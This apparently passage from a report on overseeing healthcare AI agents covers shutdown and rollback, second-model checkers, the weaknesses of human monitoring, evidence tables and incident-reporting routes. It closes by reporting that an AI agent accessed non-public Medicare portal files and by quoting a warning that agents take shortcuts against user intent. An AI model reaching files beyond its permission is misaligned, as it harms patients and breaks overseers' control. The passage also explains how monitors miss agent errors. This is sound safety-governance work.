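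Staff also have to be able to work without the agent. A health system that relies on its telephone agent as heavily as WellSpan does may hesitate to switch it off on a Monday morning, even with good reason to worry. The handbook recommends rehearsing a shutdown, which can reveal gaps in the backup plan, such as a step that depends on an employee who does not work nights.

Stopping an agent does not correct the errors it has already made, so the Digital Transformation Agency also asks for rollback to "the last known safe state". Rollback can restore software and sometimes a database, but it cannot help a patient who has already taken the wrong tablet.

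Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause harm. If an agent moves an appointment by cancelling the old slot and then booking a new one, stopping it between the two steps leaves the patient with neither. It is safer for the agent to book the new slot before cancelling the old one. Staff would also need a list of unfinished tasks after every stop.

### Checking by a second model

A second AI model can check an agent's work faster and more cheaply than a person can. Doctronic uses one to review its renewal conversations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that a second agent check new tasks against an organisation's rules before the first agent carries them out. They recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a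 general survey of agent safety, describes automatic checks at every stage, from filters on incoming text to permission gates before an action.

How much a second model helps when it checks an agent's work depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent makes 50 serious errors in 10,000 prescription renewals, and the checker catches 80% of the errors that are visible in the conversation. If all 50 are visible, it catches 40 and misses 10. But if 30 of them happened because the patient left something out or the software misread a label, the checker reads the same incomplete or wrong text and can't detect them. It then catches 16 of the other 20, and 34 errors remain.

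Checks against an independent source, such as Hippocratic AI's calendar check, avoid this problem. A second model that checks the first agent's work may also agree with it too readily, because models tend to adopt the view of the latest authoritative input, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*. Hiding the first agent's conclusion until the checker has reached its own would reduce this risk.

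### Whether a person can watch an agent

Many companies promise that a human monitors their agents. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, an opinion article in the health news outlet STAT, Goodman and Morgan (2026) doubt that this monitoring achieves much. They compare the monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. The monitor sees only the cases that the agent passes on, so monitoring depends on the agent recognising its own limits. They argue that AI is much worse at this than at solving diagnostic puzzles, and that companies may have little incentive to improve this ability unless regulators push them.

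Their criticism fits the telephone agents well, because a call in which the agent misses a symptom never reaches a nurse's queue.

Requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of using an agent, and the approval can become careless. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations in a row without a problem and looks less closely at the 201st. A very low rate of overruled recommendations could equally mean that reviewers have stopped checking or that the agent is good, but a hospital may take it as proof of the latter.

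Both objections are right, so no form of human oversight works just because a person is present. The phrase "human on the loop" has no fixed meaning. Goodman and Morgan use it for experts who take over difficult cases, and the handbook uses it for somebody who reads a log afterwards. A hospital should ask the vendor what the human sees, how soon they see it, and what prompts them to look.

Agents are easier to monitor when some of the information about their actions comes from other sources. Guidance from cybersecurity agencies recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with other logs. In healthcare, useful outside signals include pharmacists' queries and emergency visits by patients recently rated non-urgent. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) also suggests tracking unusual patterns of action, how often clinicians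 overrule the system, and whether it performs worse for some groups of patients. But the cybersecurity agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can follow, and that their logs may be too long and repetitive for anyone to find the important entries.

Hospitals could also test reviewers by mixing drafts with known errors, written for fictional patients, into the normal queue and counting how many errors the reviewers catch. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The calculations above assume that reviewers recognise every error, and the measured rate would replace that assumption. Reviewers who expect an occasional test may also read more carefully.

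Even a careful reviewer depends on how the agent presents a case. Goodman and Morgan call for studies of basic questions, such as whether doctors do better with bullet points or a short summary, and how many possible diagnoses an agent should list. Companies own much of the data for such studies, so researchers can do them only if the companies choose to share it.

### Which methods have evidence from real care

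Research on healthcare agents is still mostly experimental. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine systems designed to explain their work. None of the studies reported prospective use with patients, and few described structured human oversight. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found 58 relevant sources, but only 12 concerned agents in the strict sense. It describes its framework as a proposal that still needs testing. Both reviews stopped searching in 2025, so they miss most of the deployments that now matter.

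Evidence from actual deployments exists for only some of the methods:

| Method | Evidence from real care |
|---|---|
| Approval before each action | In Utah, reviewing physicians wanted more information before some of the recommended renewals |
| Widening freedom in stages | Utah's published results cover only the first phase |
| Automatic checks against an independent source | Hippocratic AI reports fewer false booking claims since it added its calendar check |
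| Silent running | Hospitals have used it for predictive models, which do not act |
| Approval rules based on harm and reversibility, narrow permissions, delays and stop mechanisms | Mainly argument and experience from other kinds of software |

The evidence in the first and third rows comes from the companies' own reviewers or audits. It shows that the checks found problems, but not how many problems they missed or whether fewer patients came to harm.

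The lack of trial evidence matters more for some methods than for others. A hospital does not need a clinical trial to know that an agent without access to the medication list cannot change it. But it would have to measure whether nurses notice errors during a two-hour hold, because that depends on human behaviour.

### Reporting a harmful action

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend that hospitals treat harm from AI like any other safety event, recording it in their own incident system and, where appropriate, sending a version without names to a Patient Safety Organization. These federally listed organisations collect confidential reports and look for patterns across hospitals. The Joint Commission also has a process for sentinel events, the most serious safety events, such as an unexpected death. The FDA has its own reporting system for AI that is a regulated medical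 device.

Most testing, limiting and monitoring of these agents is voluntary. American hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries, but doctors' offices are exempt. These duties would not cover most administrative agents, because they are not medical devices.

The guidance's argument for voluntary reporting is that heavy regulation could hold back useful products, and hospitals probably do share more when their names stay secret. The drawback is that patients and the public rarely see the reports. Federal law generally keeps reports to a Patient Safety Organization confidential, even from patients who sue, although those patients can still get their own medical records.

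Staff can report an agent's mistake only if they know an agent was involved, and staff in an emergency department may not know. Asking on the incident form whether AI was involved would help if staff had a way to find out.

Patients can complain too, but they have to work out where:

| What went wrong | Where an American patient can go |
|---|---|
| An AI renewal in Utah | Doctronic and the state's AI office |
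| A wrong booking or a lost message | The clinic, the state health department, or the Joint Commission if it accredits the organisation |
| Harm from software that is a medical device | The FDA's MedWatch programme |
| An insurer's refusal | The insurer's appeals process, then Medicare or the state insurance regulator |
| A false entry in the record | The provider, with a request for an amendment |
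| A breach of privacy | The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights |

In Britain, patients can report problems with medical devices, including software, through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

Apart from Utah's office, these routes existed before AI agents and apply whether software or a person made the mistake, so the patient does not have to prove that an agent was responsible. But a regulator may receive ten complaints about late appointments and never learn that the same agent booked them all. A patient who suspects an agent was involved should give the date and time of the call or message, and ask the clinic to save the recording and logs before they are routinely deleted.

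Sometimes an agent affects an organisation that does not operate it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was not deployed for healthcare opened non-public files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Limits on any agents Medicare used would not have stopped it, so the scheme depended on the portal's access controls and on somebody reporting the intrusion.

The Australian government was not told about the June access until September. Unless the portal's operators had noticed it themselves, they lost about three months in which they could have checked which files the agent opened and warned anyone affected. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had commented on an incident with an AI agent and warned that agents may find shortcuts that achieve a goal but conflict with the user's intention.
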